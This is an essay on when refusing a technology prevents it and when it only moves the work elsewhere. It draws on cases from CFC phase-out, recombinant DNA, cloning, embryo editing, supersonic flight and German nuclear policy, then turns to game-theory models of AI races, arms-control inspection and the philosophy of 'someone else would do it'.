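American industry had insisted that it had no affordable alternatives. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, and equipment worth over $128 billion depended on the chemicals. The first version of the protocol required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. At later meetings, governments changed this to an almost complete phase-out by the end of 1995. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund financed by rich countries covered their extra costs.

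On its own, a ban in rich countries might have moved CFC factories to countries outside the treaty. The protocol's trade rules, set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, discouraged this. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of products containing CFCs, and to discourage and stop subsidising exports of the technology for making CFCs. A company that moved its factory to a non-member would lose its customers in every member country, and a non-member would have trouble selling its fridges abroad. Each new member shrank the market outside the treaty, which made staying out more expensive. A non-member could still trade with members if it showed that it was obeying the protocol's limits.

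The fund also encouraged countries to join, and the OECD considers the separate effect of these rules difficult to isolate. In a 1996 report on the trade provisions, Duncan Brack concluded that they had helped significantly to attract members and limit the damage to the ozone layer.

The OECD's figures allow a rough check on displacement. They cover the use of CFCs and halons, a related group of firefighting chemicals, in 19 countries and the European Union, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroys. Between 1986 and 1994, use fell by about 943,000 tonnes in the places that cut back and rose by about 59,000 tonnes in the others, with China responsible for three quarters of the rise. Even if the cuts had caused all of that rise, it would have offset only about 6 per cent of them. Much of the rise probably had nothing to do with the cuts, since more people in China and India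 were buying fridges and the treaty still allowed use there to grow.

Substitutes also arrived faster and cost less than the industry had predicted. The chemical company DuPont said in 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given suitable incentives. Some users found they didn't need a replacement chemical. Texas Instruments redesigned its production so that its circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved more than $300,000 a year.

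One team used models to estimate that the protocol will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer and about 2.3 million deaths from the disease among people born in the United States by the end of this century, as CTV News' *International treaty signed in 1987 to save ozone layer* reports. The American atmospheric research centre NCAR puts the figures for the original 1987 treaty alone at 223 million cases and 1.0 million deaths, so roughly half of the benefit came from the later, tighter limits. NASA's *A World Without The Montreal Protocol* describes a simulation in which the ozone layer falls to well under half its healthy thickness worldwide by 2065 and radiation that damages DNA rises by more than 500 per cent.

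These models compare the real world with one in which CFC production keeps growing by around 3 per cent a year while the ozone layer collapses. Governments would probably have acted before the 2060s, as skin cancer rates climbed. So the estimates are better read as the harm from never restricting CFCs than as the harm from having no treaty in 1987. But even a delay of ten or twenty years would have done a lot of damage, because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades.

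### How scientists caught the secret production of CFC-11

The protocol banned production of CFC-11, which was mainly used in foam, by 2010. After that, the only emissions should have been leaks from old foam and equipment, shrinking every year. But as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* recounts, the amount in the atmosphere began to fall more slowly in 2013, apparently because someone was making CFC-11 again.

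A growing difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres suggested that the source was in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also contained more of other industrial gases in autumn, when winds bring air from eastern Asia, pointing to a source there. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Rigby, Park and colleagues combined frequent measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of how winds carry the gas. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, with most of the increase around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase.

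The Chinese government at first disputed the evidence, according to Caixin Global's *China continues to dispute mounting CFC pollution evidence* (2019). But it had already begun inspecting factories in 2018 and promised stricter enforcement. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*, found that global emissions fell by 26 per cent in a single year, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the cheating began. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (±30 percentage points) of the fall since 2014–17. The pandemic's economic slump didn't cause the fall, which came before it.

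The secret production of CFC-11 is a clear case of others doing refused work on a large scale. Montzka and colleagues estimate that it averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. Developing countries' reported production had peaked at under 50,000 tonnes a year in the late 1990s. Much of the secret CFC-11 is still inside foam and will leak out for decades. But if production stays down, the secret production will add less than a fifth as much chlorine to the atmosphere by 2100 as it would have if it had continued.

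The inspections can't explain everything, because Chinese officials found far less illegal production than the measurements implied, and nobody has identified where the rest of the global increase came from. The illegal producers may have stopped because they expected to be caught. They were also unusually easy to detect, because even if a factory hid its accounts, gas escaped from its products and scientists in other countries could measure it, which is true of few other technologies.

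The treaty still exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators expected this use to decline and release very little. It instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, according to an April 2026 study reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The resulting emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. In November 2026 members failed to agree on new monitoring stations or stronger measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat, although they have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. The Antarctic ozone hole was unusually large in 2026, but NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes its size to the weather and still expects the layer to recover later this century.

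### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut genes from one organism and insert them into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to hold off on giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and on inserting DNA from animal viruses.

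As far as anyone knows, scientists kept to the pause. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the risk, for example by using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. They advised against a few of the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that the risks were lower than people had feared.

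The rules displaced some work. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to make insulin in bacteria needed the highest level of containment to use the human gene. It flew to England to borrow a laboratory at Porton Down, a former centre of biological weapons research, but the experiment failed. A rival team working with the young company Genentech built the gene from chemicals instead. The rules did not cover such synthetic DNA, so the team could work in an ordinary laboratory, and it succeeded first. Diabetics could buy the insulin from 1982. The rules moved one team abroad for a few weeks and favoured a different technique, but did not delay the product by much.

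Asilomar is good evidence that scientists in a competitive field can agree to stop some experiments without a law. But the scientists there had advantages that few others have. Only a small number of laboratories could do the work, governments provided most of their funding and could withdraw it, and no company yet depended on the technique. The pause was also short and everyone expected it to end, so scientists gave up little by waiting.

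Hardly anyone at Asilomar wanted to give up the technique for good, so the episode doesn't show that scientists could have done so. It also doesn't show that the precautions prevented a disaster, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The meeting left biological weapons off its agenda while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

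Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, was born in Scotland in July 1996. Thirty years later, there is no credible report of a cloned human birth. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced one in December 2002 but never produced evidence. Many countries have made reproductive cloning a crime. The United States has no federal ban, though some states ban it, and the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning was not binding.

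A lack of demand doesn't fully explain why no cloned child exists. Human cloning may look easy to give up because, as Mechanize's founders point out, it would give a country no advantage for decades. But an American company clones pet dogs for about $50,000 each, and polo players ride clones of champion horses. A few bereaved parents or rich eccentrics would probably pay even more for a copy of a person, and one clinic could serve them without any government or large company taking an interest.

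The technique's dangers probably explain more. The Scottish team made 277 cloned embryos to get one lamb, Dolly. Chinese scientists who reported cloning monkeys in 2018 transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells into 21 surrogate mothers, and two healthy monkeys were born. When they used cells from adult monkeys, 42 surrogates produced only two babies, and both died soon after birth. A doctor who tried this with women would need dozens of volunteers, would cause many miscarriages and might produce a dying child. The doctor would then be disgraced, and in many countries would also face prison.

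Restraint is hard to separate from technical difficulty in human cloning, because restraint helps keep the technique difficult. In 2013 scientists in Oregon cloned human embryos to obtain stem cells, so the first step is possible, but nobody has run the trials that might make the later steps safer. Human cloning is therefore a real example of a technology that people have left alone for a generation, and the moral objections seem to have mattered. However, no clinic or country has seen a rival get ahead by cloning people, so the case is poor evidence about restraint under competitive pressure.

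### He Jiankui and the embryo-editing companies

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited as embryos using CRISPR. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. The twins' father had HIV, but doctors could already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm, so the girls were exposed to the risks of editing for little medical benefit. The edits also didn't match the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. A third edited child was born in 2019.

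Existing guidelines had failed to stop He, but in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then changed its criminal law so that implanting an edited or cloned human embryo could bring up to seven years in prison, and in 2024 it issued guidelines against any clinical research on heritable editing. By 2020 about 75 countries prohibited the practice and none explicitly allowed it. No other births of edited children are publicly known, which suggests that his punishment deterred others more than his example started a race.

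Companies are now adding to the pressure on this restraint. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up founded by Cathy Tie, is testing ways to repair disease-causing genes. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that the company wants to prove that the benefits of using its technology on embryos outweigh the risks. Another American company, Preventive, announced in late 2025 that it had raised about $30 million for research on heritable editing. Its backers included Sam Altman of OpenAI. Earlier that year, several scientific and industry groups in gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing.

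American law lets these companies do research with private money in most states. But since December 2015 Congress has prevented the drug regulator from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, the same restriction that blocked mitochondrial donation. A company that decides its technique is ready could do the embryo transfer in a country with weaker rules, as the New York doctor's team did in Mexico. Patients can travel too, so a ban in a few large countries would probably not be enough to prevent these pregnancies.

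Embryo editing may also become harder to resist than cloning. For now it has few medical uses, because most couples who risk passing on a serious disease can have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. But if editing could safely make children healthier or more intelligent, parents might worry that their own child would be at a disadvantage without it. Cloning has never created that kind of competition between families, and He Jiankui's experiment was too early and too crude to do so.

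### Supersonic airliners

In the 1960s the American government was paying Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner larger and faster than Concorde, which Britain and France had agreed to build in 1962. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud boom. In 1964 the government tested public reaction by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, which produced 1,253 booms in six months. By the end, about a quarter of the people interviewed said they couldn't learn to live with the booms. Opponents of the airliner also objected to its cost, and some scientists warned that exhaust from a large fleet would damage the ozone layer. Congress stopped the funding in March 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land.

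Concorde and the Soviet Tu-144 had both flown before Congress voted, so neither was built because the Americans had stopped. No country started a new programme to fill the gap, and Britain and France made only 20 Concordes, of which 14 went into airline service. Rivals therefore replaced almost none of the abandoned American project, even though they had a finished product and no American competitor.

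The ban on overland flight helped keep the fleet small. Concorde didn't have the range to cross the Pacific without stopping, so routes across the United States would have been valuable. In practice it could fly at full speed only over the sea, and the transatlantic routes became its main business. But Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concordes in January 1973, a few months before the ban was final, although the FAA had proposed it in 1970. Fuel was another problem. Concorde used several times as much per passenger as a jumbo jet, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within a year of the ban. Only the British and French national airlines bought the aircraft, with heavy government support, and they retired it in 2003.

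The American rule limited speed instead of noise, so a quiet supersonic aircraft was as illegal over land as a loud one, and manufacturers had little reason to design a quiet one. On 6 June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban within 180 days and regulate noise instead, with final noise standards due by June 2027. The technology has also improved. In January 2025 the American company Boom flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground, and in October NASA made the first flight of the X-59, an experimental aircraft that should produce a quiet thump.

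No supersonic airliner carries passengers today. If one returns to service in the 2030s, the American refusal will have contributed to a delay of decades and perhaps to a quieter design, but it will not have prevented supersonic travel. The case shows that a government with a large market can limit a technology by refusing to allow its use at home, even after other countries have built it.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

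Restraint can hold for years and still do harm if people replace the technology with something worse. Germany had 17 nuclear reactors at the time of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Within months the German government had closed eight of them and decided to shut the rest by the end of 2022. It kept to this plan even after Russia cut gas supplies to Germany in 2022, except that it let the last three reactors run until April 2023.

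The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out. They used hourly records from German power stations to model how each station would have run if the reactors had stayed open, then compared this with what happened. They found that coal-fired power and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear output. They then calculated how much extra pollution the coal had produced, how many people breathed it and how much it raised their risk of death. In a 2019 working paper, they estimated that it caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year. In the 2022 journal version, they estimated the total cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. They judged this to be much more than the likely benefit of avoiding nuclear accidents and waste.

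Nobody can identify the 1,100 people, because the figure comes from a model of average risks. It covers the first years after Fukushima, and Germany has since closed many coal-fired stations and built a lot more wind and solar power, so we can't assume that the same number die each year now. Some supporters of the phase-out argue that it strengthened political support for renewable energy. If they are right, Germany would have had less wind and solar power without it, and the true number of extra deaths is lower. The risk of a nuclear accident is hard to quantify because serious accidents are so rare. But coal pollution kills people every year without any accident, and the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the phase-out to have saved lives in that period.

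No country built reactors to replace Germany's, although some of the imported electricity was nuclear. German companies burned more coal than they otherwise would have, in existing power stations. In the simple model, *h_S* would then be the harm from coal. That harm was so much greater than the harm from nuclear power that even partial replacement made the refusal do more harm than good.

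## When refusal prevents and when it only displaces

What follows a refusal depends heavily on what can replace the technology, who can supply the replacement and what they gain from supplying it, as Germany's turn to coal illustrates. These and a few other conditions help explain why some refusals kept a technology out of use for decades while others only moved the work elsewhere.

### Seven conditions

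A refusal is easier to keep up when those who could break it would gain little or have to wait years to benefit. Blinding lasers added little to an army's rifles and artillery, but a company selling strong encryption in 1999 could find customers quickly. Still, a technology with large benefits can be stopped. Grace points out that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

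When a technology has a good substitute, users lose less by giving it up, and so anyone who breaks a ban on it can earn less. Couples who can have their embryos tested have little reason to pay for embryo editing. The substitute also has to be less harmful than the technology it replaces, and coal was not less harmful than nuclear power.

The number of parties able to build a technology affects how easily they can agree and how much one withdrawal achieves. If three independent groups each have a 50 per cent chance of success, one withdrawal lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 87.5 to 75 per cent. With ten such groups, one withdrawal hardly changes that chance.

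Some technologies need a scarce input, such as enriched uranium. Whoever controls that input can stop builders who never agreed to refuse the technology, as the United States did when it pressed France not to sell South Korea a plutonium plant. This power can weaken because customers have a reason to design products that don't need the input. European satellite makers eventually designed satellites without American parts.

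Violations also have to be detectable, because undetected cheating goes unpunished. Scientists discovered the secret production of CFC-11 by measuring the air in neighbouring countries, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for nearly two decades.

If a technology harms the people who build it, self-interest will deter some of them without a ban. Grace observes that almost nobody eats sand, and people don't need an agreement to avoid it. But builders have to know about the danger, and those whose products mainly harm other people have much less reason to stop.

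Finally, a rule has to cover whatever people would turn to instead, whether another supplier, country, technique or product. American export controls left foreign encryption companies free to sell, and the early rules on recombinant DNA did not apply to synthetic genes. The Montreal Protocol limits each country's consumption of CFCs as well as its production, so a country can't comply by closing its factories and importing CFCs instead.

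### How the cases compare

In the table, "yes" means a condition favoured the refusal and "no" means the condition worked against it. The ratings are rough judgements, and the outcomes go only up to 2026.

| Refusal | Small or slow private gain | Good substitute | Few able to build | Scarce input | Visible violations | Harm falls on builder | Rule covers alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
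| Encryption export controls | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Delay, then displacement |
| Satellite export rules | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Displacement |
| Google's exit from Maven | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Displacement |
| US refusal to fund IVF research | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Displacement to private clinics |
| US limits on stem cell funding | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | Delay |
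| Nuclear non-proliferation | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Prevention in most states |
| Biological weapons ban | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Prevention in some states, not in the Soviet Union |
| Blinding laser ban | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Prevention, some change of form |
| CFC phase-out | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Prevention of most further use |
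| Recombinant DNA pause | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Short delay, change of form |
| Human cloning bans | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Prevention so far |
| Heritable gene editing bans | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Delay so far |
| US refusal of supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Delay |
| German nuclear phase-out | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Prevention in Germany, with more coal |

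In all four displacement cases, the private gain was large and quick, users had no good substitute, and the rule did not bind other suppliers. The third condition holds in any displacement case, because work can move only to someone the rule does not bind, so finding it in all four is weaker evidence than it seems.

Several cases don't fit these conditions well. Nuclear weapons offer a frightened government an enormous gain, yet only nine states have them. The biological weapons ban covered nearly every alternative developer, and the weapons were of limited use to a nuclear power, but the Soviet Union expanded its programme. Hidden violations alone may be enough to undo a ban, so the conditions evidently can't just be added up. Concorde's makers already had an aircraft when the Americans stopped, but nobody filled the gap, probably because supersonic airliners lost money. Conditions also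 change, as they did for the nuclear-powered cruise missile that Russia revived.

These cases are here because they are well documented, and many abandoned projects leave little record, so the share of rows containing "prevention" is not a success rate. Successful bans may also be overrepresented, because people who favour restraint like to write about them. Anyone rating the conditions knows how each case ended, which makes it easy to judge the private gain small wherever a ban held. Even if every condition were a plain yes or no, the seven could combine in 128 ways, far too many for 14 cases to show which conditions matter.

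### Two kinds of race

People who think restraint is hopeless often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Each side does better by building the technology, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither built it. *Against racing to AGI* attributes this view to those who want their country to race for advanced AI.

Grace gives a simple version of an arms race with this structure. Building weapons costs one unit, and if one side has more weapons than the other, it takes everything the other owns, which is worth ten units. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

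| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A builds | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A loses 1 by building and 10 by holding back. A therefore builds in either case. B reasons the same way, so both build and each loses 1.

Grace then supposes that if anybody builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both sides lose everything they have. If they survive, the original rules apply. A lone builder gives up one unit for an even chance of winning ten or losing ten, so building alone is worth −1 on average.

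| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to build if the other builds. Both sides stopping and both sides building are stable outcomes, but everyone is much better off if both stop.

Which game the two sides are in depends on the chance of destruction, *p*. A lone builder's expected payoff is 9 − 20*p*, which falls below zero once *p* passes 45 per cent. The game is a prisoner's dilemma up to that point and an assurance game between 45 and 90 per cent. Above 90 per cent, neither side would build even if its rival did. Grace made up the stakes, and the lower threshold depends heavily on them. If each side lost 100 units from destruction instead of 10, the assurance game would begin at about 8 per cent.

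Conditional refusal works well in an assurance game. A can promise to stop if B stops, and B has reason to believe it, because A would lose by building alone. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, B has no reason to believe the same promise, since A would gain 9 by breaking it. The promise can work if the game repeats and each side responds to the other's building by building too. A cheat then gains 9 once and loses 1 in every later round, so neither side gains by cheating if each values the next round at least 90 per cent as much as the present one. Repetition doesn't help if the first winner can end the contest.

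Even in an assurance game, each side needs confidence that the other will hold back. If the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, A should hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B will too. If the chance is 60 per cent, A needs to be only 50 per cent sure. A unilateral refusal can also succeed if B sees it in time and agrees about the danger. But if B thinks the danger is slight, B will build, and A stands to lose ten.

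Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar division with a fuller model of two states that either race or pause. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If the states are evenly matched in a fairly predictable, winner-takes-all contest, the model's formulas imply that both race when a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does.

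The model also has an awkward case in which one state is well ahead. The leader may prefer to pause even if its rival races, while the state behind sees a chance to overtake and races. A conditional promise doesn't help, because the state behind gains by racing whether or not the leader pauses. Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once, between racing and pausing, so the model can't show what happens when states slow down step by step.

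Racing is not always the best response, even to a rival that is certain to race. In another of Grace's models, one side chooses how to divide its effort between speed and safety, while its rival puts all its effort into speed. Half of the first side's safety work also benefits the rival, and unsafe AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom. If the first side puts everything into safety, it gives up its 50 per cent chance of finishing first, but this is its best choice because it makes the likely winner safer. Grace acknowledges that the result is sensitive to the numbers.

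### Why states resist inspection

A state can prove that it has stopped by opening its territory to inspectors, but few states do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspectors who can find forbidden weapons can also find weaknesses. Inspection must therefore reveal enough that a cheat would probably be caught, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack or to build up its own forces. Suppose inspectors need at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation to deter cheating, but access that gives them more than a 40 per cent chance makes an attack attractive. Then no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

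In Coe and Vaynman's model, if this conflict didn't exist, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The inspected state could allow enough access to convince the other.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is their starkest example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that hid these programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

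Agreements have been easier to reach when they didn't require inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could count them. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Inspectors could have checked compliance, but Britain feared they would expose what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". In general, a weapon is easier to monitor if it is large, slow to make and unlike anything civilians use.

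Careful design can also ease the conflict. In the 1980s American negotiators first demanded inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised they couldn't accept the same inspections themselves. The treaty that eliminated land-based intermediate-range missiles relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

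The three settings that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is important, though fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of that spending. Visibility was not enough to save the naval treaties, which Japan and Germany abandoned in the 1930s; governments that detect a violation still need a way to make the violator stop.

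### How a treaty can make joining pay

The economist Scott Barrett thinks a treaty must get countries to join, make them comply, and require large changes. Negotiators can easily meet one requirement by giving up another. Barrett (2008) points out in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that nearly every country joined the United Nations climate convention and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions.

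The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required some countries to cut emissions, but it had almost no means of enforcement. The United States stayed out. Canada joined, and by 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a looser limit for that period or miss the target again.

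The Montreal Protocol instead relied on its trade rules. Barrett argues that the threat to cut off trade was credible because members themselves wanted to stop production moving to non-members. The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make the replacements, so they gained a new market when the treaty closed the old one. Barrett accepts that the starting conditions were unusually favourable, since ozone loss harmed every country and the replacements were fairly cheap.

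Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, explain how such a threat can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game more like the assurance game. Imagine ten countries that each earn 1 from trading with each of the others. Giving up a harmful product costs a country 2 more than it gains from its own restraint, and it benefits from other countries' restraint whether it joins or not. Without a treaty, every country carries on. Now suppose that members and non-members stop trading with each other:

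| Other countries that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 − 9 − 2 = −2 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 − 2 = 7 | 0 |

Once six others have joined, the next country does better by joining too. A treaty can get past this tipping point by taking effect only when seven countries have signed, so that no country loses by joining too early. There is some evidence that the Montreal Protocol worked this way. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, used the dates when countries ratified the protocol to estimate how they influenced one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the study shows that early members led others to join because of the trade restriction. In the simple model of refusal, this effect is a negative replacement rate.

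But trade threats are risky. Countries may retaliate, and a severe penalty may not be credible if it also hurts those imposing it. In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory experiments, groups tried to link trade to cooperation more often when any one player could force the link on everyone, but they then coordinated less reliably. They did better overall when the link needed enough votes to pass the tipping point. Penalties are also hard to apply if the forbidden process leaves no trace in the finished product. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators planned to ban trade in goods made using CFCs but dropped the idea as unworkable.

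### Conditions that policy can change

Governments and others created many of these conditions, though people who judge a refusal hopeless often treat them as fixed. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but reached a similar agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which by then let each government monitor the other's missiles without inspectors. Companies developed replacements for CFCs faster once regulation created a market for those replacements. Maas suggests in Verfassungsblog that governments could also lock a field into a different approach by redirecting investment in equipment.

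Norms can change countries' incentives without a treaty. *Earth stewardship* describes how a prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination problem if each country prefers to do its part as long as most others do theirs. Grace notes that even people who find Victorian clothes beautiful rarely wear them in the street, because it would seem odd. But disapproval does much less to deter someone who expects fame or a fortune, and the norm against editing embryos did not stop He Jiankui.

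A government can prepare to refuse a technology before deciding whether to do so. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes". In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he favours creating the option to stop, but warns that international controls could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage.

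Preparing to monitor a ban also takes time. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on inspections of missile factories until 1987, about four decades into their arms race. A government that starts working on inspection only when a dangerous technology is close may not be able to monitor a ban when it needs to.

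## Does "someone else would do it" justify taking part?

Even if refusing would only hand the work to someone worse, the argument for taking part still needs the moral premise that people ought to do whatever leads to the least harm. Philosophers have argued about that premise since the 1970s, often using the example of a chemist with a job offer.

### George and his keener colleague

In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. George has poor health and can't find work, and the strain of relying on his wife's job is damaging their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older man replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone without his scruples,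 who will probably push the research harder.

A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would tell George to accept because his family would be better off and the weapons would develop more slowly. In the simple model, the replacement rate is 1 and the substitute does more harm than George would.

Williams denies that this answer is obviously right, though he doesn't claim that it must be wrong. He objects to the reasoning behind it because it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. Consequentialists hold George just as responsible for research he could have prevented his colleague from doing as for research he does himself. On their view, George would have to drop his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans meant that keeping them would lead to a worse outcome. Williams thinks a person who lives like that loses his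 integrity.

This explains why George hesitates but doesn't much help him decide. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) points out that Williams offers little beyond advice to consult one's commitments, and that a utilitarian will ask whether those commitments are worth having.

### Glover on making no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, took the consequentialist side. One of his examples is a scientist who thinks his country shouldn't develop chemical weapons but works on them because someone else would if he didn't. Glover observed that if this is a good excuse, it covers almost anything, since somebody will always agree to be a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Yet he thought anyone who judges acts by their outcomes would find the excuse hard to refute.

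Glover deals first with people who say their own contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. Before the next raid they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred plates. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, but every villager still goes hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one lunch. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who is one of a thousand on a weapons project. It doesn't apply to an engineer whose place somebody else would fill, because then the total harm is the same whether or not that engineer takes part.

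In that engineer's case, Glover recommends looking at side effects. A scientist who refuses may find more useful work elsewhere, while the other candidates may not care whether their work is useful. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues who respect him, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover writes that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Refusals might also build on one another in what he calls a spiral, as in a run on a currency, where each sale gives others a reason to sell.

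Joining has side effects too. Glover imagines the scientist taking the job and working as slowly as he can without getting fired. This would delay the weapons, but someone who deceives his employer every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

Williams doubted that side effects could settle George's case. If taking the job has the best outcome, a consistent consequentialist should regard guilt about it as irrational and give it little weight. And George is too obscure for his refusal to set an example. Glover accepts that a scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might do better to take the job, but he thinks a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have had a great effect. A leading technology company is more like Russell than George. Competitors and governments notice when it stops, so the side effects of refusing may matter more than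 the work it gives up.

Some people would refuse even if the side effects favoured joining. Glover names their principle after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that the lie may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thinks this principle can put the refuser's clean hands above the people who suffer because of the refusal. He tests it on another of Williams's characters, Jim, a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain will free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Glover could admire a man who couldn't bring himself to do it, but he has no patience with one who cites an article by Bernard Williams and says he must keep his integrity even though nineteen people he could have saved will die.

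### Harm that people do together

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thought that people who look only at the effects of their own act can miss what is wrong with it. In one case, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit argues that each shooting may still be wrong because it belongs to "a set of acts that together harm other people". On his view, the people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. If ten companies build a dangerous machine and any one of them would have been enough, all ten belong to the group.

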